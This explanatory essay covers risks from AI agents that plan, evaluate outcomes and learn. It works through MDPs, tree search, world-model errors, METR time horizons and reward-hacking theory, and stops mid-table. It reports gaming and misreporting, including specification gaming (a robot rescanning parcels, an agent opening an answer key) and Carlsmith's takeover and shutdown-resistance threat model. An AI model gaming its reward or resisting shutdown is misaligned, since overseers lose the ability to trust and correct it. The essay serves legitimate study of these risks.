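# Risks from AI agents that plan, evaluate outcomes, explore, learn and act

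## What a planning agent is

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue an objective. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots, programs that play board games and, more recently, language models with access to a web browser or a command line. A planning agent is an AI agent that chooses actions by predicting and scoring their results, and then carries out the actions it chose. Many planning agents also try unfamiliar actions to gather information, and adjust themselves based on what happens. These capacities make an agent useful, but they also let it do damage that nobody intended, because a system that can find a clever way to achieve its objective can also find one that its designers would have forbidden had they thought of it.

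### The loop

*Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) describes the simplest planning agent as if it were an office procedure. The agent observes its environment to establish what situation it is in. It uses a predictive model (its world model) to work out what each available action would lead to. It scores each action on the predicted result, performs an action with the highest score, and then observes again. A learning agent also compares what happened with what it predicted and corrects the world model, the scores or both.

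Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a depot. Its designers give it 1 point for every parcel it delivers, and it can deliver one per step. An operator holds a switch that turns the robot off. The far wall has a door that the robot has never opened. At each step, the robot observes where it and the parcels are, predicts what would happen if it fetched a parcel, stood still or tried the door, scores each outcome, and then acts.

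The usual mathematical frame for this is the Markov decision process. Time runs in separate steps. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article, sets out what happens in each: the agent receives a representation of the current state s, performs one of the actions a available in that state, and one step later receives a reward r, which is a real number, and faces a new state s′. The state holds everything about the present situation that bears on what comes next, which in the depot includes the positions of robot and parcels and whether the switch is on. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each next state and reward, given the present state and action. How the robot got into the state makes no difference, and the word "Markov" signals exactly this. The agent's world model is its own approximation of p. (A real robot sees only what its cameras show and has to estimate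 the state. A variant of the model handles that complication.)

A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. "Always deliver the nearest parcel" is a policy. To compare policies one has to add up rewards that arrive at different times, and the common practice is to discount the later ones by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a parcel delivered in the next step counts for 1 point and one delivered in the tenth step counts for 0.39. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total of these discounted points from that state onward. If the depot robot delivers one parcel every step forever, the value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. With γ = 0.99, the value is 100, and events far in the future affect the robot's choices much more.

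The agent can now score each action by adding the reward it predicts for the next step to γ times the value of the state it expects to follow, averaging where several states are possible. Delivering a parcel scores 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Standing idle for one step scores 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot delivers. Looking more than one step ahead requires a search algorithm. The world model has no data about the door, so any score the robot assigns to opening it is a guess.

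An agent can use the same arithmetic to learn. Suppose the conveyor belt jams and a delivery that should have earned 1 point earns 0. The outcome is then worth 9, but the robot had estimated 10. A common rule moves the estimate part of the way towards the outcome. If it moves one tenth of the way, the estimate falls to 9.9.

### Reward, value and goal

The designers define the reward. Holtman describes the reward function as software that runs at the end of every time step and returns a single number. In a company's system, it might query a database for the profit made. The depot robot's reward function might count barcode scans at the delivery shelf.

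Value is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come, and it can be wrong. It can also differ from the reward the agent earns now. A robot waiting out a one-step jam and a robot in a depot with no parcels left both earn 0, but the jam has a value of 9 and the empty depot has a value of 0.

A goal is what the agent's behaviour aims at, though this term is less settled. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, by Barto and Richard Sutton, rests on the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. The hypothesis is about what a reward signal can express, and it does not imply that a system trained on a given signal ends up aiming at it. For example, if every parcel in the training depot went to a blue shelf, a robot that aims to deliver parcels would have earned the same reward as one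 that aims to carry things to blue shelves.

Since the reward function does not settle the matter, researchers also look at behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) defines a measure of how far a system's behaviour in a Markov decision process aims at a given utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes). The measure builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming it has that goal helps predict its behaviour. Researchers can apply the measure to a candidate goal, a class of candidates, or a set of variables that the goal might concern. They have to choose these themselves, so a researcher who doesn't think of shelves may miss a goal that concerns the blue shelf.

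### Why malice is not needed

The loop can be described without mentioning feelings. Suppose a chess engine is playing White and Black threatens its queen. For most of White's moves, the engine's search finds a reply that captures the queen, and its evaluation gives those positions low scores. One move protects the queen and scores higher, so the engine plays it. Saying that the engine saw the danger is fair shorthand, but adding that it feared for its queen doesn't help predict its next move. Likewise, an agent can get in people's way without resenting them. If the depot robot's world model predicts that waiting at a closed gate will mean fewer parcels moved, the robot pushes through because that scores higher than waiting.

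*The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint on human override of AI systems, requires only that an agent's behaviour be well approximated as maximising some objective function. The agent need not be sentient, be evil or have values in the human sense. The absence of malice is therefore no reason to dismiss the risk, though that does not show that any particular agent is dangerous. The preprint rightly notes that its formal argument needs four further assumptions.

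Researchers concerned with more immediate harms also set aside questions about the mind. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) state in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that they are not writing about consciousness or moral agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) observe in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that a robot can cross a room without having humanlike beliefs about the room.

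The term "agent" is disputed. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out that philosophers commonly explain agency through beliefs and desires, which AI systems are not known to have, and they prefer to speak of autonomy. Both terms describe the same mechanism. Another objection is that calling systems "agents" excuses people from responsibility for the harm they cause. Chan and colleagues reply that calling a system agentic shifts no moral responsibility away from humans, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

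### Four test cases

A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is colder than the setting. This makes it an agent under the broad textbook definition, which covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. But it predicts nothing, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes it as a delegated system rather than an agent, partly because it only compares the current temperature with the setting. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) leaves out thermostats, bottle caps and forest fires because none of them does anything close enough to planning with a model of the world.

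Some researchers doubt that a firm line separates agents from other systems. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. It can be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20°, and calling that goal meaningless requires a standard from outside the system. *Agents and Devices* (2018) treats even a working thermostat as a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses adaptation as the test. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known of the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent.

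These difficulties apply mainly to definitions based on inputs and outputs. Whether a system contains a predictive model and uses it to choose depends on its internal workings, and the broken thermostat clearly does not. But a system's workings can be hard to see. Carlsmith leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft with long and flexible strategies, represents the long-term consequences of its actions at all.

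A chess engine qualifies as a planning agent because it predicts positions, scores them and makes its move. Carlsmith counts the game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero as planners, and he does not require a planner to keep learning while in use. One network in the Go program AlphaGo is harder to classify. It picks a move directly from the board and plays at a high level even without any search through future positions. *Agents and Devices* notes that "it wants to win" describes this network far more briefly than a list of its numerical weights would. Carlsmith prescribes no particular algorithm. He requires only that a system do something close enough to modelling and choosing that predictions made on that basis are correct.

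A route planner for a human driver predicts travel times, scores the routes and picks the best, but the driver decides whether to follow it. Because the software does not act, it is not a planning agent, although it would become part of one if someone connected it to the steering. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call this a mediated environment, where a system affects the physical world only through human intermediaries. How much protection this gives depends on the human, and a driver who follows every instruction without checking it provides very little.

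The hardest case to classify is a language-model agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools so that its outputs become actions. Mitchell and colleagues rank such systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the surrounding program only prints the model's output. At successive levels above that, the output determines which branch of the program runs, then which tool is used and with what settings, then whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code. Systems from the middle levels up therefore act, but it is harder to say whether they predict and score outcomes, since they may have no separate world model or value function. The model might write a plan, then write that one step would delete a file, and then write a different step. Carlsmith cautioned in 2021, when GPT-3 was the leading example, that a language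 model's outputs need not show whether anything like planning produced them. It seems reasonable to treat a language-model agent as a planning agent to the extent that its choices change when their predictable results change, which an experimenter can test.

### Describing a risk profile

A system's risk profile is the set of ways it can cause harm, together with the system properties that each depends on. The depot robot might strike a worker, and that risk depends on its weight and speed. It might also stack parcels in front of a fire exit if its objective takes no account of exits. Researchers have not agreed on which properties matter. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, found that one author uses "temporal coherence" for something others discuss as memory.

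Carlsmith uses a list of three properties to analyze a single harm, the permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI systems. He gave this a probability of about 5% by 2070, and a year later more than 10%. A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It does *agentic planning* if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans that serve its objectives. It has *strategic awareness* if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, and would use the prediction in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game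 of Go. The depot robot lacks it too, unless its world model includes the operator and the switch.

Chan and colleagues cast the net wider and treat agency as a matter of degree. They name four characteristics that tend to increase it:

- underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so;
- directness of impact, the degree to which it affects the world with no human in between;
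- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if built for a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time or rest on long-range predictions.

They illustrate this with a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system does all of this when given a topic, and the user does not need to say which papers are relevant and would not be able to. By the same reasoning, they do not consider many factory robots agentic, because these run unattended for long periods but do only what their makers specified. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed agents, adopted the list to characterise the systems it covers.

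Kasirzadeh and Gabriel turn description into grading. They score a system from 0 to 5 on autonomy (how far it acts without external direction), efficacy (how much it can change its environment, weighted by how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality. Their four worked examples are by now older systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
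| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The efficacy scores come from a grid that crosses the agent's degree of control with the kind of environment: simulated, mediated or physical. A system with few actions in a physical environment scores 3, the same as a system with intermediate control in a mediated one. The depot robot would therefore get the same score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, which is odd given the difference in the damage they could do. AlphaGo also fits the grid badly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say it has complete mastery of its simulated board, and comprehensive control of a simulated environment should score 3, but they give it 1 because it can affect only the outcome of a game. They offer the scores only as rough guides for use before deployment. Their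 observation that the profile belongs to the system as deployed is more useful in practice, because the same underlying model can have a very different profile once somebody gives it new tools.

All three schemes describe how much an agent could do with its objective, but not whether the objective is the right one, so an agent that scores high on every scale could be harmless or disastrous. They also have no separate entry for exploration or for learning after deployment, so two depot robots could get identical descriptions even though one of them will eventually try the door.

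## Planning: searching for actions with a model of the world

An agent that counts only its next reward misses plans whose rewards come later. Suppose the depot robot could use one step to fetch a trolley and then deliver three parcels at once. Fetching the trolley earns 0 in the next step and delivering a parcel earns 1, so a robot that considered only the next reward would never fetch it.

The robot can solve this by searching. It lists the actions available now, uses its world model to predict the state each one leads to, lists the actions available in those states, and repeats this to some depth. The result is a tree whose branches are possible futures. At the end of each branch, the robot uses its value function to estimate the reward still to come. It then works back towards the present, giving each state the score of the best action available in it, with later rewards discounted by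 γ.

Suppose the robot plans two steps ahead, with γ = 0.9 and a value of 10 for the state at the end of either branch. Delivering one parcel in each step scores 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 10. Fetching the trolley first scores 0 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.8, so the robot fetches it. When the outcome depends on chance, the robot averages the scores of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the trolley is missing half the time, and the robot can then deliver only one parcel in the second step, fetching it scores 9.9 on average, so the robot delivers its parcel instead. Fetching the trolley scores higher only if the chance of finding it, according to the world model, is above about 56%. In a board game, the opponent chooses some of the moves, and a typical chess engine assumes that the opponent will choose whichever is worst for the engine.

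Search is difficult because the number of possible plans grows rapidly with their length. With 10 actions to choose from at each step, there are 100,000 plans of 5 steps and 10 billion plans of 10 steps. A practical planner examines only a tiny fraction of these, and much of its strength comes from choosing the right ones to examine.

### Tree search in AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero, a program by the company DeepMind that plays chess, shogi and Go, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree one position at a time and mostly where the moves look good. A neural network takes a position as input and gives two outputs: a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess at what is worth examining, and a value, which estimates how the game will end. The program then runs hundreds of simulations or more before each move. A simulation starts at the current position and works down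 the tree, choosing in each position s the move a with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value found by earlier simulations that went through the move, and P is the network's probability for the move. N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, gets a value for it from the network, and updates Q for every move on the path to it.

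Suppose that after 100 visits the search has tried one move 80 times, with Q = 0.6 and P = 0.5, and another move 4 times, with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.2. With c = 1, the first move's total is 0.66 and the second's is 0.90, so the next simulation examines the second move. If that move keeps giving poor results, its total falls and the search turns to other moves. In competitive play, AlphaZero then makes the move it has visited most.

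AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of each game, so its world model is exact. Its successor, MuZero, learns its model. One part of MuZero turns observations into an internal state, another predicts the next internal state and the reward for a given action, and a third produces the move probabilities and the value. The tree search runs on these internal states. DeepMind trained the parts only to predict rewards, values and moves, so the internal state can leave out anything that doesn't affect them. This works well for video games, where most of the picture is irrelevant to play. In a depot, though, the same training would not teach the model to represent a fire exit that never affects the parcel count.

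### The same system without search

The network can also play without search, by making the move it rates most probable. In 2017, DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's direct predecessor, both ways. It had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. (A 400-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about ten games for every one lost.) Even without search, it was roughly as strong as the earlier version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

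An operator can get better moves from the searching version by letting it run more simulations, with no further training, whereas the network alone gives the same answer however long it has. This matters for safety because a test of a planner can understate what the planner will do with more search.

Even without the search, AlphaZero's network retains some of what the search found, because training repeatedly adjusts the network to match the moves the search selected. Researchers also disagree about whether a large enough network could do something like a search within a single pass. The number of layers limits how many steps it could do in sequence, but nobody has shown that this limit is low enough to rule out planning.

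### Planning in text

A language-model agent usually plans in the text it writes, without a search tree. It proposes actions, predicts their results and revises its choice. Nothing guarantees that it considered any particular alternative, or that it would judge the same plan the same way twice.

Developers can add structure to an agent's planning by sampling several plans and having the language model rate them, or by attaching a separate world model that predicts what a command would do before the agent runs it. Without a separate world model, any information the agent has about consequences is in the language model's weights, and it is debatable whether the agent has a world model at all.

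The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it might not need one, because an agent can keep looking at the world itself. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that under certain conditions it must have one. They make these assumptions:

- The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward function. It has finitely many states, its probabilities do not change over time, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent always has at least two actions and sees the full state.
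- The agent takes a goal as input and returns an action. Goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals ("go to the gate, then the shelf"), or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. With δ = 0.1, for example, it does at least 90% as well as the best possible agent.

If n is greater than 1, anyone who can query the agent can then work out an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

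√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways and see which one it chooses. Suppose a conveyor belt sometimes jams, and the depot robot can succeed either by getting at most k jams in 100 tries or by getting more than k, but must commit to one option with its first action. A competent robot picks the more likely option. If its choice switches at around k = 30 as k increases, the belt jams about 30% of the time. The questioner can learn this from the robot's choices without examining its internals.

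For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when n = 101 and 0.0075 when n = 10,001. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. An agent that cares only about the very next state doesn't need a model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could extract any information about the probabilities from its choices. They also tried a version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the third assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

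The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but it does not imply that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues state that it does not show what the agent uses the information for. It also covers only agents that see the full state, which no robot or language-model agent does. The guarantee is weak for rare events, so an agent could meet every condition of the theorem and still treat a rare accident as impossible. If a transition has a probability of 1 in 1,000, then with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself.

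Richens and colleagues also see a safety benefit. Several proposals for checking an agent's plans need an accurate model of its environment, and that model could be obtained from the agent itself. So far they have obtained models this way only in small artificial environments.

### Where the model is wrong

Small errors add up over a long plan. If a world model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 100 steps of a plan right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. This is why most planners carry out one step, observe the result and plan again. If the depot robot expects a trolley and finds none, it has lost only one step. Replanning helps much less when the mistaken step can't be undone, such as driving off a loading dock.

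A subtler problem is that planners are drawn to plans on which the model errs in the plan's favour. Suppose the robot compares 100,000 plans that are all really worth 10 points, and its model's scores are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point, as often too low as too high. The robot picks the plan with the highest score. If the errors are independent, that score will be about 14.4 on average, and the plan is still worth 10. With only 10 plans to compare, the top score would average about 11.5. More search therefore makes the overestimate worse, even though the model is no less accurate than before. (Errors in the value function get picked out in the same way, and the next section takes these up.)

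In the depot, the error might be a glass partition that the world model represents as open space. A robot that compares three familiar routes will probably never evaluate a route through the partition, but one that compares every route will find that the shortest goes through the glass. With the opposite error, where the model represents an open passage as a wall, the robot loses some time and may never detect the error, because it never chooses that route.

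*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) tests what happens when an agent relies on a world model to check its commands before running them. In the paper's example, a clean-up script is meant to delete the contents of a folder whose location is stored in a setting. The world model assumes the setting exists, as it would on GitHub Actions, a service that automatically builds and tests software, and predicts a harmless clean-up. The setting does not exist on the agent's development machine, so the script deletes system files.

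They wrote descriptions of 700 short scripts, had a language model write the scripts, and ran them on a real system. They then compared the results with the predictions of two world models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model. A prediction of the printed output counted as correct only if it matched exactly. The exit code, a number that indicates whether a script succeeded, is easier to predict.

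| How the script really ended | Scripts | Qwen-AgentWorld: exit code right | Code World Model: exit code right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 612 | 97% | 88% |
| Error | 13 | 31% | 8% |
| Ran out of time or memory | 75 | 49% | 1% |

Qwen-AgentWorld got the printed output right 48% of the time and Code World Model 23%. Imgrund and colleagues designed the scripts to be hard, so these are not everyday error rates, and their headline figure of 95% wrong predictions comes from the worst category, scripts that depend on things outside the machine. The table also shows that both models lean towards predicting success. This matters more than the error rates, because a planner will pick actions that the model wrongly predicts will succeed. Most scripts did succeed and only 13 ended in an error, so a model that always guessed "success" would show the same pattern. An agent that used such a model as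 a safety check would still miss the failures.

Better training could fix some of these failures, such as the errors both models often made when a script printed a very long output. Others will remain, because no program can work out in advance how long every other program will take to run, and no model can determine the state of a network it has not observed. Both models did better than one might expect on scripts with misleading names or with instructions planted in their comments. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted these scripts' output correctly more than 90% of the time.

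### Strong plans without motives

A planner with a perfect world model could still be dangerous, and some writers think the danger comes from the quality of the plans rather than from any goals the system has. The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues this through a story about a language model that only answers questions and has no memory, goals of its own or ability to act. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a few lines of code that would query the model for ideas, query it again for a program to carry out each idea, and run all the programs.

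The code is a crude agent, but the model could write it without having the goal of becoming one. It only had to recognise that such a program might work, as a model good at answering questions would. In the story's darker branch, the user runs the code, the programs begin improving and coordinating one another, and the result kills everyone. The moral is that great skill at general tasks makes dangerous options available, and that an agent is the most effective means of carrying them out.

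A model that only plans can still be dangerous, because people will act on good advice. If the model may not call itself, it can propose calling another model. If it may only advise on running a factory, its advice may include a new technology that is dangerous in anyone's hands. The essay acknowledges that a plan does nothing until somebody executes it. In the main version of its story, the user reads the code and decides not to run it, and nothing bad happens. It would be harder to decline if an agent were working to get the code run.

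The objection seems correct but incomplete. A person who reads plans and can refuse them is a real safeguard, and the essay's claim that a few lines of code could lead to catastrophe assumes a model far more capable than the code demonstrates. But the safeguard works only if the reader can tell a bad plan from a good one and has time to check. Many language-model agents now run the code they write without anyone reading it first. The argument about motives matters less for those systems because planning and execution are no longer separate steps.

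### How long a task agents can complete

Since errors accumulate, the length of task an agent can finish roughly indicates how coherent its plans are. The nonprofit METR measures this length for language-model agents. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the agent's running time, which is usually much shorter. The time horizon also differs from the planning horizon, which is how many steps ahead an agent counts consequences.

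METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It has each agent attempt every task about six times, then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If a 16-hour task took 500 actions and any error made the agent fail, the agent would need to get 99.86% of its actions right to succeed half the time. It probably makes more mistakes than that and corrects many of them.

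METR attaches several limits to these numbers:

- Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using, because few of them are that long.
- The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier work.
- The human times are those of a newcomer to the project. Someone who knows the code already would be faster.
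- A horizon is not a threshold below which everything works. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

The exact values are also uncertain. In an analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might cut the best models' horizons by around 30%, but could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. The forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, so the trend is more reliable than any single value. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,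 reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

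Results from real work are lower. Without human intervention, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that the benchmark charts mislead, and argues that the gap is widening. OpenAI's figures suggest a horizon of a few hours at most for this kind of work, although the tasks and scoring differ from METR's. The figures are rising quickly, from 23% and 13% in March 2026. TechRadar adds that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

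## Evaluating outcomes: when the value function differs from what was meant

A planner with a perfect world model can still pick the wrong plan if it scores the results wrongly. Sometimes the value function misjudges how much reward will follow from an outcome, and more experience can correct that. Errors in the reward function, which may omit or misstate something the designers care about, are harder to correct because more experience only makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong objective. Researchers use the term "specification problem" for this gap between the written objective and the outcome the designers wanted.

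The depot robot's reward function counts barcode scans at the delivery shelf. The designers want deliveries, and a scan normally means a delivery. But the robot could also lift one parcel on and off the shelf all day and earn a point each time. This would be specification gaming, which means scoring well on the written objective in a way the designers did not want. Many researchers call it reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses "reward hacking" only for exploits aimed at the reward or the measuring mechanism, and the scanner trick would also fit that narrower definition.

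Specification gaming differs from both incompetence and disobedience. A clumsy robot that drops parcels gets a low score, and longer training should improve both its score and its deliveries. The scanning robot already has a high score, and longer training would make it scan faster. A robot disobeys if it enters an aisle after an operator has told it to stay out, whereas the scanning robot does exactly what its reward function rewards.

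With language-model agents this last distinction blurs, because two objectives are in play: the reward function that shaped the model in training and the instruction a user types. An agent that opens an answer key after the user has asked it to work alone disobeys the user, and it may do so because similar shortcuts earned reward in training. (A later section takes up goal misgeneralisation, where the training objective was correct and the agent pursues something else anyway, and reward tampering, where the agent changes the process that produces the reward.)

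### Two early cases

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms copy programs with random changes and keep the copies that do best on a fitness function, which serves as a reward function. In one story, a graduate student evolved programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One program requested moves extremely far away, which crashed its opponents, so it won by default.

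The evolutionary algorithm found the winning program and kept it because an opponent's crash counted as a win. The program itself may not have planned anything. A planning agent could find the same trick within a single game if its world model included the opponent's memory limits.

In the other case, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes training a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. In Thorstad's retelling in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the reward depended on the brick's height, and the arm learned to gain height by turning the brick instead of stacking it. The designers had replaced what they wanted with something easier to measure, whereas the tic-tac-toe student did want wins, and the flaw was in what the software counted as a win.

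Neither trick hurt anyone, and a programmer who notices one can close the loophole. The stories are also weak evidence of how common gaming is, because Lehman and colleagues chose 32 from 90 submissions for being surprising.

### How more search makes a flawed score worse

Errors in the scores mislead a planner in the same way as errors in its world model. The more plans it compares, the more it overrates the one it picks, an effect decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. If every plan is truly worth 0 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the planner overrates the highest-scoring plan by about 1.54 on average when it compares 10 plans, 2.51 when it compares 100 and 3.24 when it compares 1,000.

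The curse alone causes disappointment more than damage. If the plans also differ in true worth, again with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 10 is truly worth 1.09 on average and the best-looking of 1,000 is worth 2.29, so more search still finds better plans. Their scores are twice as high as they should be, and a designer who knows this can halve them.

Searching through more plans does harm when the largest errors are in the scores of bad plans. Suppose one in every 1,000 plans open to the depot robot involves scanning the same parcel repeatedly, and these plans score higher than all others. A search through 10 plans will include a scanning plan about 1% of the time. With 1,000 plans, the chance rises to 63%, and with 10,000 it is over 99.9%. The company would therefore have a useful robot until it bought the faster processor, even though the reward function was already flawed.

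Training can produce the same pattern. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments that compared a proxy, the reward the agent receives, with the true reward, which represents what the designers want. Both rose at first, but then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. In one of the cited studies, Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

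### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when a designer can rule such a collapse out. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the functions rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁(π) is the expected total of discounted true rewards under policy π, and J₂(π) is the same total for the proxy rewards. The proxy is unhackable if no change of policy that raises J₂ lowers J₁.

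Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order to the owner, so the omission is safe. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, whereas the owner would prefer the other two rooms.

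Even the safe omission is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy ranks the first robot higher (0.5 against 0), but the true reward ranks the second higher (1 against 0.5). Skalse and colleagues prove that across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value.

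The simplest version of the proof uses mixtures of policies. If the proxy is unhackable and neither function is constant, some policy is best by both functions and some policy is worst by both. The robot can mix these two by choosing one at random before it starts and then sticking to it. Suppose the true reward of another policy equals that of a mixture with a 40% chance of the best policy, while its proxy reward equals that of a mixture with a 60% chance. A mixture with a 50% chance is then better than this policy by the true reward and worse by the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the proxy is unhackable. Any such disagreement leads to the same contradiction, so the two functions must agree on every policy. A longer argument extends the result to policies that depend only on the current state, and so can't depend on an earlier random choice.

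The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step, but almost nothing about how the environment responds. The problem remains even if the designer considers only policies that score well, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. For any finite list of policies with some variety in it, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, though the designer would still have to find it.

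This standard is very strict, and Skalse and colleagues themselves say it is arguably too strict. A proxy fails it if the proxy and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. A hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, and they noted in 2022 that developers had usually managed to avoid hacking in practice.

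*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, gives a definition closer to what a company would want to know. It compares the agent with a reference policy, such as the way the depot runs today, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Such a proxy is hackable if fully optimising it leaves the designers worse off than the reference policy does. An imperfect proxy can be unhackable under this definition, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method produces unhackable proxies, given its assumptions.

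### What a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how much a designer loses by leaving something out of a robot's objective. In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person can include only J of these attributes in the robot's objective, and the robot then raises its score as far as it can.

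They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. With starting values chosen for illustration, and no attribute able to fall below 0, the sums come out like this:

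| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
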